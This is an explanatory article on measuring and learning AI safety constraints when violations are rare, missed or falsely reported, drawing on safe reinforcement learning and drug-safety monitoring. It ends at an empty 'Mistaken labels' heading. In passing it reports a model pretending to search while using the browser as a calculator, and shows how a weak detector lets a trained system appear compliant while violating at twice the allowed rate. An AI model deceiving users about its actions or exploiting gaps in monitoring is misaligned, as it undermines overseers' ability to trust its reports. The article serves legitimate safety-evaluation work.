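# Learning and enforcing safety constraints when violations are rarely and noisily observed

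## How a safety violation is observed, reported or missed

A safety constraint is a limit on what a system may do, or on how often a harmful outcome may occur. For example, a robot arm might have a maximum force, a self-driving car a minimum distance from other cars, and a chatbot a limit on how often it gives dangerous advice. A violation is an event that breaks the constraint, whether or not anyone notices it. Developers need a record of violations to train a system to avoid them and to check the system after release. That record is often poor because violations can be very rare, witnesses may overlook them or blame the wrong cause, and some harms become visible only months later.

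Two fields have dealt with the problem at length. Safe reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error under constraints, has a precise definition of a constraint. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, has worked with incomplete reports for six decades.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually write the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces this framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. At each step t, the system is in a state sₜ, which holds everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and it takes an action aₜ. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward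 r(s, a) measures how well the action served the task. A policy, written π, is the system's rule for choosing actions. An episode is one complete run, such as a conversation, a task or a drive.

All of this belongs to an ordinary Markov decision process. The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a), a number for how much harm the action did, and a limit b on the cost that may build up. The problem is then to find the policy π that

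maximises E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b.

Σₜ sums over the steps of an episode, and E averages over the episodes the policy would produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A system with several constraints has a separate cost and limit for each. *SGPC* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, still starts from this formulation.

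A simple cost is 1 at a step where a violation occurs and 0 at every other step. If γ is 1 and an episode contains at most one violation, the expected cumulative cost is the share of episodes with a violation, and b is the highest share that the constraint allows. For example, a limit of one violation in 10,000 conversations means b = 0.0001.

Because the constraint governs an average, a policy can stay within its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A stricter constraint requires the cost to stay under a limit at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on a robot, where one breach can ruin the hardware. They note that engineers often enforce such rules with a separate safety filter because a learning algorithm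 has trouble guaranteeing them.

The standard form also assumes that the agent observes the cost at each step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the agent acts and then receives both a reward and a cost from its environment. A simulator can supply the cost because its programmer wrote the cost function, but on a real road or in a real conversation, somebody has to detect the harm before a cost can be recorded.

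The training algorithm depends heavily on that detection. A common method subtracts λ·c from the reward, where λ is the weight on the cost c, and updates the weight after each round of training by the rule λ ← λ + α(measured cost − b), where α is a small step size and b is the cost limit. The weight rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. If the detector misses half of all violations and raises no false alarms, the measured cost is half the true cost, so the weight stops rising once the true cost has fallen to 2b. The system then appears to satisfy the constraint while committing violations at twice the allowed rate.

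Sometimes there is no cost function. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) use the example of a self-driving car. Travel time is easy to write down as a reward, but it is hard to write a formula that covers every aggressive lane change and risky overtake. So they infer the cost from an evaluator's judgments of stretches of driving.

### From the event to the count

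After release, reports from people replace the cost signal. Harm occurs, someone notices it, attributes it to the system and reports it, and someone else classifies and counts the report. Each step misses some true violations, and most steps also add false ones.

Suppose an assistant holds 1,000,000 conversations with a true violation rate of 1 in 10,000, where a violation is advice that damages the user's health. That makes 100 violations and 999,900 harmless conversations. The million conversations are the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which a violation could have occurred; for a medicine it would be doses or patients, and for a car, miles. The table follows the 100 violations from occurrence to report, using rates that are invented but not extreme. Half of the affected users notice the harm, 40% of those suspect the assistant, and a quarter of those report it. After harmless conversations,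 one user in 50,000 also reports an illness that had some other cause.

| Step | What drops out | What comes in | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm occurs | | | 100 violations |
| Someone notices it | Harm with no visible trace | Normal events that look like harm | 50 violations |
| Someone links it to the assistant | Harm put down to another cause | Illness with another cause | 20 violations |
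| Someone reports it | Cases where the user does not know how to report, or does not bother | Mistaken reports | 5 true reports, 20 false |
| Someone codes and counts it | One report filed under the wrong heading | One report filed twice | 25 entries: 4 violations, one of them counted twice, and 20 mistakes |

The final count of 25 suggests a violation rate of 1 in 40,000, a quarter of the true rate. Four fifths of the entries report violations that the assistant did not commit. A reader can't infer either fact from the count alone, because the missed violations and the false reports partly cancel out.

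Safety violations can be hard to notice. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester note in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that a recommender system cannot observe its users' state of mind, and that a machine often has no sensor for the wear in its joints. According to WHO's *The Importance of Pharmacovigilance* (2002), only the patient knows what a drug actually did, and a doctor's report is an interpretation of the patient's account.

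Someone must suspect a cause before a harm can be linked to it, and that person may suspect the wrong cause or overlook the right one. Drug regulators at first invited reports only from physicians, on the argument that their diagnostic training would keep out chance associations. According to WHO, studies then showed that different health professions observe different kinds of drug problem. Accepting reports only from physicians therefore reduces false reports but misses many harms of the kinds that physicians seldom see.

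Underreporting is a well-known problem. WHO put the share of doctors who take part in any reporting system at 5%. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites evidence that compliance is low even when reporting of vaccine reactions is mandatory. It adds that people can report an event accurately only if they are able to monitor for it.

How reports are coded determines whether anyone can see a pattern in them. Drug safety has a common dictionary of medical terms, MedDRA, so that two patients' descriptions of a headache are filed under one heading. AI has no equivalent, and Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that hospitals with different coding standards may file the same fault of the same AI system as unrelated incidents. Duplicate reports cause the opposite problem by making one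 incident look like several, and *Pharmacovigilance in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* lists them among the known defects of drug-safety databases.

The reporting rate is the share of true violations that someone reports, here 5 in 100. It is the product of the three human steps (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25), so improving just one step has a limited effect. If every user who suspected the assistant sent in a report, the rate would rise only to 20%, because the other 80 victims never suspected it. Reports alone also don't show how frequent violations are. WHO stresses that nobody can tell how often a drug reaction happens without figures on how much of the drug people consume. If the assistant's 25 reports became 50 next month, the cause might be twice the harm, twice the use, or a newspaper article that prompted people to write in.

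A developer can run an automatic detector over the conversations instead of waiting for reports. The detector's sensitivity is the share of violations it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it leaves unflagged. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, a detector would flag 80 of the assistant's 100 violations and about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in fourteen would be a real violation.

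### Rarity, noise and delay

A poor record of violations can have three separate faults, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

When violations are rare, even a perfect observer has few to observe. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect safety violations to be very rare in the logs of real systems, and add that operators often take a constraint so much for granted that they never write it down. A test of the running example's assistant on 1,500 conversations before release would have an 86% chance of containing no violations. Observing more conversations solves this problem, as does deliberately searching the situations where violations are most likely. Over the full million conversations, a perfect observer would count about 100 violations, give or take about 10 by chance, which is precise enough for most purposes.

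Noisy observers miss some violations and report others that never happened. Observing more conversations does not make them more accurate. If the same detector screened ten million conversations, it would produce 800 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, the same proportion as before. The developer has to check a sample of conversations carefully to estimate how often the detector errs, and then either correct the count or improve the detector.

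A delayed violation has happened but cannot be seen yet. Unlike a missed one, it will eventually turn up. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline on how many patients should take a new drug before approval, calls for treating some of them for a year because certain serious reactions may appear only after six months. Analysts can wait for late reports or estimate from past experience what share has come in so far. If they do neither, the most recent month will always look the safest, even if the system has not changed.

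### Why drug safety is the model

These problems arose early in medicine. In 1937, a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed 107 people in the United States. The law that followed in 1938 required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018, *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*).

Drug trials before approval cannot find every adverse reaction, mostly because they include too few people. For a drug intended for long-term use against a non-life-threatening condition, the European Medicines Agency expects in its guideline that about 1,500 people will be treated in total. It does not expect such a programme to characterise reactions that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. WHO calculates that doctors would probably have to treat and observe 15,000 patients before they recognised a fatal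 blood disorder that affects 1 in 5,000, assuming that the disorder never occurs without the drug or that the link is otherwise clear. Trial patients are also selected, and tend to have fewer other illnesses and take fewer other medicines than the people who will later use the drug.

Thalidomide made this gap a policy issue. Doctors in more than 50 countries prescribed the drug as a sedative and for morning sickness, and *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* gives an estimate of 12,000 infants born with malformations, of whom 40% died. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations, normally present in about 1.5% of babies, had reached 20% among those whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy. His letter is often treated as a forerunner of the modern drug-safety report. It was better evidence than most such reports because it compared the rate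 among exposed women with a background rate and showed a thirteenfold difference, whereas a typical report describes one patient and gives neither rate.

Governments responded by setting up schemes to collect the letters. The United Kingdom started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected reactions voluntarily, and in 1968 the World Health Organization began to pool reports from ten countries. The UK scheme now handles about 60,000 reports in an average year, according to Cave in *‘The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated’*. Such schemes accept incomplete data because, unlike any trial, they cover everyone who takes the drug.

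### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Balendran and colleagues want to apply the whole system of drug safety monitoring to medical AI, under the name "algorithmovigilance". Much of it transfers, but drugs are simpler to monitor than software.

A drug tablet sold this year has the same composition as one sold last year, but a developer can change an AI system at any time, and reports about the old version may be of little use in judging the new one. Balendran and colleagues therefore want each report to record the version, the hardware and the other software involved. They also note that regulators have mostly approved "locked" medical systems, which stay fixed after approval. A general-purpose assistant doesn't have to stay fixed, so the count of its exposure may have to restart from zero with each substantial update.

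Doses are also hard to define. A million conversations could come from a million people with one question each, or from 20,000 people who each return 50 times. The exposure is the same in both cases if the harm comes from a single bad answer, but not if it builds up through long use, as dependence on the assistant might. For harm that builds up, conversations are the wrong unit for measuring exposure.

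Drug reporting and AI incident reporting may differ most in who records the outcome. Health professionals have always supplied most drug reports. In 2014, only about 7% of reports to the British regulator came directly from patients, according to the MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*. Few people see a professional about something a chatbot told them, and the public databases of AI incidents draw largely on the press.

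AI developers have some advantages over drug companies. They can count how often their system was used from their own logs. They can also rerun the same conversation through the same version a thousand times without hurting anyone, whereas a doctor may have to give a patient a drug again, at some risk, to confirm that it caused a reaction. But the logs cover only what passed between the user and the assistant, so they usually don't show whether the user followed the advice or what happened as a result.

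## Estimating a rare violation rate from imperfect observations

A developer can get the exposure, which is the denominator of the violation rate, from usage logs. The numerator is harder to get because somebody has to find the violations. When violations are rare, most tests find none, which is also the simplest case to analyse.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each of n test episodes has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The probability that all n are free of violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p grows, and it reaches 5% when

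(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n episodes with no violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no violations would be less than 5%. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one observed violation and 6.3/n after two.

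If the assistant in the running example had no violations in a test of 1,500 conversations, the upper bound on its violation rate would therefore be 1 in 500, which is 20 times its true rate of 1 in 10,000. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 conversations without a violation, and the assistant would pass that test only one time in twenty.

A bound is also a poor basis for comparing two systems. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small language model to avoid a particular security flaw in the code it wrote. The original and retrained models each typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs, so a test of that size could not show whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to establish that the retrained model failed less often.

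The rule so far assumes that the observer catches every violation. If the observer has sensitivity s, an episode produces a detected violation with probability ps instead of p. Putting ps in place of p in the derivation gives an upper bound of

p ≈ 3/(ns).

The bound from 1,500 clean conversations rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 400 if sensitivity is 80%, and to 1 in 50 if it is 10%.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

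In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for topical acne treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

If the physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% on the error rate. If they found none in the first 500, the bound would be 0.6%. A system that prescribed wrongly for 1 patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of making no errors in the first 100 cases, but less than a 1% chance of making none in the first 500. These figures assume that the physicians recognise every wrong prescription. If they recognised only four in five, the bounds would rise to 3.75%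 and 0.75%. Neither review would catch a skin reaction that began after the patient started the treatment.

The weekly sample tightens the bound slowly. A physician who checked 20 randomly chosen prescriptions a week would need 25 weeks to bring the reviewed total to 1,000 and the bound to 0.3%. Recalculating the bound every week also raises the separate problem of repeated looks at the data. The sample has to be random, because if the physician picked cases that looked difficult, their error rate would not be the system's error rate.

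In an earlier Utah pilot with larger review stages, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they found no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 1.2% after the first stage and 0.24% after both. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes the first stage as 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10% of prescriptions. The difference matters if the system handles some drugs worse than others, because a clean record on blood-pressure drugs would then be weak evidence about antidepressants.

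Checking a random 10% of renewals has the same effect in the formula as a sensitivity of 10%. If the random checks find no errors after N renewals, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/(0.1N), which is 0.3% for 10,000 renewals.

### Correcting a count of flags

An automatic detector can check all conversations instead of a few hundred, but most of its flags may be false. In the running example, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity raises about 80 true flags and 1,000 false ones, so a developer who used the flag rate as the estimated violation rate would get a figure about 11 times too high.

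The low base rate is the cause. There are about 10,000 harmless conversations for every violation, so a detector that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 produces ten false flags per violation. For half of the flags to be real, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.992%.

If the developer knows both error rates, the count can still yield the true rate. Let f be the share of conversations flagged, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Flags come from violations that the detector catches and from harmless conversations that it flags by mistake:

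f = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the running example, f is 0.00108, the numerator is 0.00008, and the denominator is 0.799, which gives the correct p of 1 in 10,000.

When violations are rare, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. Suppose the developer believes the specificity is 99.9% but it is really 99.89%. The detector then raises about 1,100 false flags instead of 1,000, for a total of 1,180 flags. The correction still subtracts only 1,000, which leaves 180 flags counted as true and an estimate of 225 violations, more than double the true number. If the specificity were really 99.91%, the estimate would be about minus 25. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If it were really 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would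 be 87 instead of 100.

Specificity is hard to measure this precisely. If reviewers checked the detector on 100,000 conversations known to be harmless, they would expect about 100 false flags, give or take 10 by chance. The measured specificity would then be 99.9%, give or take 0.01 percentage points, which is as large as the error that doubled the estimate. Even if both error rates were known exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would make the estimate from a million conversations 100 violations, give or take about 40.

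If the error rates are unknown, the violation rate cannot be recovered, because the flag count gives one equation with three unknowns. The following cases all produce about 1,080 flags per million conversations.

| True violations | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 99.892% | 0 | 1,080 |
| 100 | 80% | 99.9% | 80 | 1,000 |
| 1,080 | 100% | 100% | 1,080 | 0 |
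| 10,800 | 10% | 100% | 1,080 | 0 |

With more conversations, we could measure f more precisely, but we could not rule out any of these cases. Adding a second detector would not be enough either, because running both on the same conversations yields only three independent numbers (the shares flagged by both, by the first only and by the second only), and there are five unknowns.

### Auditing a random sample

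Reviewing only the conversations that a detector flags shows how many flags are false but gives no information about the violations it missed. To estimate both, people need to review a random sample of conversations that includes some the detector did not flag.

Let N be the number of conversations in a group, n the number reviewed and v the number of violations the reviewers find. With subscripts F for flagged and U for unflagged, the estimated number of violations is

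N_F (v_F / n_F) + N_U (v_U / n_U).

If reviewers check n of the N conversations in a group, each reviewed conversation counts for N/n conversations. Suppose they check one in ten of the 1,080 flagged conversations and find 8 violations, then check one in twenty of the 998,920 unflagged ones and find 1. The 8 count for 10 each and the 1 counts for 20, so the estimated total is 100 violations, or 1 in 10,000 conversations. Without the weights, 9 violations in about 50,000 reviews would give a rate of 1 in 5,600, almost double the weighted estimate, because reviewers checked a larger share of the flagged conversations. The weighted estimate doesn't require knowing the detector's sensitivity or specificity.

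Neyman allocation minimizes the error for a fixed number of reviews by assigning them to each group in proportion to N√(q(1 − q)), where N is the number of conversations in the group and q is the share that contain violations. This quantity is about 280 for the flagged group and 4,500 for the unflagged group, so 94% of the reviews should go to unflagged conversations, even though only one in 50,000 of them contains a violation. The unflagged group is so large that a small error in its estimated rate changes the estimated total considerably.

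With a budget of 2,000 reviews, the allocation rule assigns about 120 to flagged conversations and 1,880 to unflagged ones. The reviewers would probably find no violations among the 1,880, but by the rule of three up to 1,600 missed violations could remain, which is too imprecise to tell a good detector from a poor one. To estimate the total with a standard error of 20 violations, the reviewers would have to check every flagged conversation and about 48,000 unflagged ones. A plain random sample from all million conversations would need 200,000 reviews for the same precision.

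The detector's scores can reduce the number of reviews further. Most detectors compute a score and flag conversations above a threshold, so the developer can treat those just below the threshold as a third group. If 10,000 such conversations contained 15 of the 20 missed violations, about 16,000 reviews of unflagged conversations would be enough instead of 48,000. The developer doesn't know these shares beforehand, so usually starts with a small pilot sample and a deliberately high guess for the unflagged group.

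Reviewers make mistakes too, and the weights magnify them. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 10,000 as a violation, the audit would add about 100 false violations to the total and double the estimate. A second reviewer should check every violation found among the unflagged conversations. Even a perfect audit corrects only the total, so a model trained on the detector's flags would still learn from incorrect individual labels.

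### Rates too low to sample

Some violations are unacceptable even at a rate of one in a million runs, and a random sample of practical size is unlikely to contain one. When the true rate p is small, the standard error of a rate measured from n runs is about √(p/n). Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes 10 million runs.

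OpenAI has come closer to that scale than most. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply before its release. To check for new kinds of misbehaviour, they looked at about 700,000 conversations from after the release of GPT-5.4 and set a detection limit of 0.00286%, or about 20/n, where n is the number of conversations. The limit is higher than the rule of three would give because they required a new kind of misbehaviour to appear ten times and allowed for up to ten such kinds. It holds only if the audit notices every kind that appears ten times. They add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

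#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes violations more common in the test than in ordinary use, then weights them to correct for the difference. If P(x) is the probability of situation x in ordinary use and Q(x) is its probability in the test, each violation found in situation x has weight P(x)/Q(x). The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of test runs.

Suppose all of the assistant's violations occur in the 1% of conversations that concern medicine doses, where the rate is 1 in 100. A tester who draws half of 1,500 test conversations from that 1% should see seven or eight violations, whereas 1,500 conversations drawn at random would probably contain none. Dose conversations are 50 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so the tester counts each violation as one fiftieth of a violation, and the estimate of the overall rate averages 1 in 10,000.

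The method requires that Q give a reasonable probability to every situation in which a violation can occur. If the tester drew only dose conversations, the estimate would miss violations elsewhere, and the tester could not tell from the data. If the tester drew other conversations too rarely, a single violation among them could dominate the estimate. In the example, one such violation would add 0.13 percentage points, 13 times the true rate.

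In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with other methods on three very small language models. The rare event was a particular token (a word or piece of a word) being the model's top choice for the next token. They first ran about 4 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to find most of the events.

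Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by activation extrapolation and then random sampling. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often those values would reach the region that produces the event. It needs no example of the event, but its estimate depends on the assumed distribution. The best version splits the internal values into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently. Wu and Hilton still think such methods are worth pursuing because importance sampling fails if its search cannot find an input that triggers the event. Their tests covered only single tokens and inputs made of independently drawn tokens, which are very different from a harmful conversation.

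In 2026, Kim and colleagues extended importance sampling to larger models and more realistic failures. They used school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be changed, and found that failures clustered around particular values. In one problem, 82% of a model's errors occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. They learned which values caused errors and sampled those more often, which cut the number of runs needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of up to 156. This reduction depends on failures clustering in a way the search can discover.

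Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied how a model's answers vary when the same request is repeated. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. To estimate such probabilities, they sampled from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often and reweighted its answers, which matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method relies on the altered model being able to produce every harmful answer that the original could, and on the automatic judge labelling the answers correctly.

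#### Splitting a rare event into steps

If harm comes in degrees, a tester can estimate a small probability as a product of larger ones. The tester finds the most severe tenth of the results, generates new cases similar to those, finds the most severe tenth again, and so on. Each step has a probability of 1 in 10, so three steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this to models that produce extremely long answers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their method uses only the models' answers, not their internal values. It also needs a graded measure of severity, and a violation that occurs without any milder precursor provides no intermediate levels to use. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues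 warn against treating the results as rates in actual use.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used a similar stepwise method on the internal values of small models in Wu and Hilton's setting. They argue that the choice of method should depend on how serious each kind of error is. Their method was usually more accurate when over- and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

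#### Extrapolating from the extreme tail

Another approach, used in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), is to measure how risk grows across the worst cases in a small test and extend the trend. A request can have a small probability of producing a harmful answer even if no test has produced one, and Jones, Tong and colleagues call this the request's elicitation probability, p. In their main experiments, they calculated p from the probabilities that the model assigned to a specific harmful text, so they could measure very small values without waiting for the text to appear.

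Jones and colleagues then convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the share that corresponds to a larger number of requests.

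For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁶ probability of causing harm and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in requests has shrunk the exponent by a third. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by another third, so the highest probability is about 10⁻²·⁷ in 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹·⁸ in 100,000. Thus, if the riskiest of 1,000 test requests had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the predicted chance for the riskiest of 100,000 requests after release is about 1 in 60.

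Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, against 34% for the tail method. In a smaller experiment, they measured how often actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku contained a key piece of the information, and the average error was a factor of 1.5.

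The forecasts assume that the straight line continues beyond the data and that requests after release resemble those in the test. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which requests happened to be in the test. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations only up to about a thousandfold, but a real release may involve a million times as many requests as the test.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared extrapolation with importance sampling on the same data. They altered a model to produce versions that fail more often, chose one, and drew about 1,000 samples from it. From these they calculated how fast the failure rate changes as the alteration weakens, and extended that trend back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. On one programming task, the altered model's failures had nothing in common with the original's,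 and importance sampling gave about 1% of the true rate while extrapolation was 31% too high. On the same task, the altered model's failures largely overlapped with those of an earlier checkpoint of the original. For that checkpoint, extrapolation was five times too high and importance sampling was close. Extrapolation relies on the trend staying straight, and importance sampling relies on the altered model failing in the same ways as the original. A large difference between their estimates suggests that one of these assumptions has failed.

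#### When the test differs from actual use

All of these methods estimate a rate for a particular set of situations, and small differences in those situations can change the rate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. One rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

Williams and colleagues used real conversations to avoid this problem and compared their forecasts with what happened after release. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Where the rate changed by at least half, the forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.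 The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, not from a change in what users asked.

Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release doesn't test the automatic grader, because the same grader labelled the replies before and after release. Its consistent errors would appear in both figures, so the forecast could match a wrong rate. For extremist content, the measured rate after the release of GPT-5.4 was 4.6 per 100,000 replies. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000, or 5 per 100,000, could have produced all of those cases.

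## Learning a constraint from sparse, missing and mistaken labels

To train a system to avoid violations, a developer needs labels that show which episodes contained a violation, and ideally at which step. An estimated violation rate doesn't provide this information. Reports leave most violations unlabelled, detectors attach wrong labels, and a reviewer often gives one verdict on a whole episode. Each problem has its own correction, and each correction depends on an assumption about how the labels went wrong.

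### Unreported episodes

The simplest way to use reports is to label every reported conversation a violation and every other conversation safe. In the running example, users report 5 of the assistant's 100 violations, so the other 95 would be labelled safe. A classifier trained on these labels would give even the most dangerous kind of advice a 95% probability of being safe.

Positive-unlabelled learning treats the reported violations as positive examples and all other episodes as unlabelled, which means that they may or may not contain a violation. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that an ordinary classifier needs only a small correction to work with such data. Let x be everything the classifier can see about a conversation, and let r be the reporting rate. If users report only real violations, and report each with the same probability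 r, then

P(report | x) = P(violation | x) × r,

and therefore

P(violation | x) = P(report | x) / r.

The developer trains a classifier to predict the probability that a user will report a conversation, then divides that probability by the reporting rate. If users report 5% of violations, a conversation with a 2% chance of being reported has a 40% chance of containing a violation. No prediction should exceed 5%, so a higher one is a sign that an assumption has failed or that the classifier is inaccurate.

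Elkan and Noto estimate r by averaging the classifier's output over reported examples held out of training. In a test with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labelled a fifth of the positives and estimated the labelling rate at 0.193 from 20 labelled examples. The estimate is accurate when x leaves no doubt that a reported conversation contains a violation, because the chance of a report is then exactly r. If x shows only that a violation is 50% likely, the classifier outputs r/2, and the estimated number of violations is double the true number.

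Without some such assumption, the data cannot determine r. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that a shortage of labels can mean either few positives or little labelling. Five true reports could come from 5 violations that users always report, 100 that they report 5% of the time, or 5,000 that they report 0.1% of the time. Most methods attribute as many of the missing labels to low reporting as the data allow, which gives a high estimate of the violation rate. A random audit is a better way to estimate r because it finds violations whether or not anyone reported them.

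False reports also make the formula overestimate violations. The assistant's users send 25 reports, of which 20 are mistaken. Dividing 25 by 5% gives 500 violations, five times the true number.

These methods may perform worse in practice than published results suggest. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) points out that many of the algorithms choose their settings using a validation set with known negatives. A developer who has only reports can't build such a set.

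### Groups that report at different rates

Elkan and Noto's formula assumes that every violation is equally likely to lead to a report. Suppose half of the assistant's ten million conversations are with health professionals and half are with the general public. Professionals recognise bad advice more often and know where to report it.

| | Professionals | Public |
|---|---|---|
| True violations | 400 | 600 |
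| Reporting rate | 10% | 1.67% |
| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Estimate with a 5% reporting rate for everyone | 800 | 200 |

The overall reporting rate is 5%, and the estimated total of 1,000 violations is correct. But the estimate makes conversations with professionals look four times as dangerous as those with the public, when they are a third less dangerous. A developer who trained on these labels would concentrate on the wrong group. Because the ranking is wrong, it doesn't help that, as Elkan and Noto note, a developer who only wants to rank conversations by risk does not need to know r.

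Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, developed a method for unequal reporting. Their main example is intimate partner violence, which doctors diagnose in only about a quarter of true cases, with rates that differ between racial groups. They give each group g its own reporting rate r_g and assume that the same x carries the same risk in every group:

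P(report | x, g) = P(violation | x) × r_g.

If professionals report six times as often as the public after the same kinds of conversation, the formula treats the whole difference as a difference in reporting rates. Professionals sent in four times as many reports, so the estimated ratio of their violations to the public's is 4/6, or two thirds, which matches the true ratio of 400 to 600. The absolute numbers remain unknown, because doubling every violation probability and halving every reporting rate would leave the expected number of reports unchanged.

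In tests on hospital records with simulated diseases, Shanmugam and Pierson recovered the relative rates more consistently than earlier methods did. Their assumption is doubtful for the assistant. A nurse who is told the wrong dose may notice the mistake and ignore it, while a patient takes the medicine, so the same conversation is more dangerous for the patient. Shanmugam and Pierson show that the method then understates the difference between the groups. They suggest comparing the method's fit with that of a model in which risk can depend on x and group together. If that model fits clearly better, an assumption is wrong, though the assumptions may still be wrong if the two fit about equally well.

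Reporting rates may also vary within a group, for instance because people report severe harm more often than mild harm. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods for handling this either estimate a separate reporting probability for each example or make overly restrictive assumptions about who reports.

### Mistaken labels

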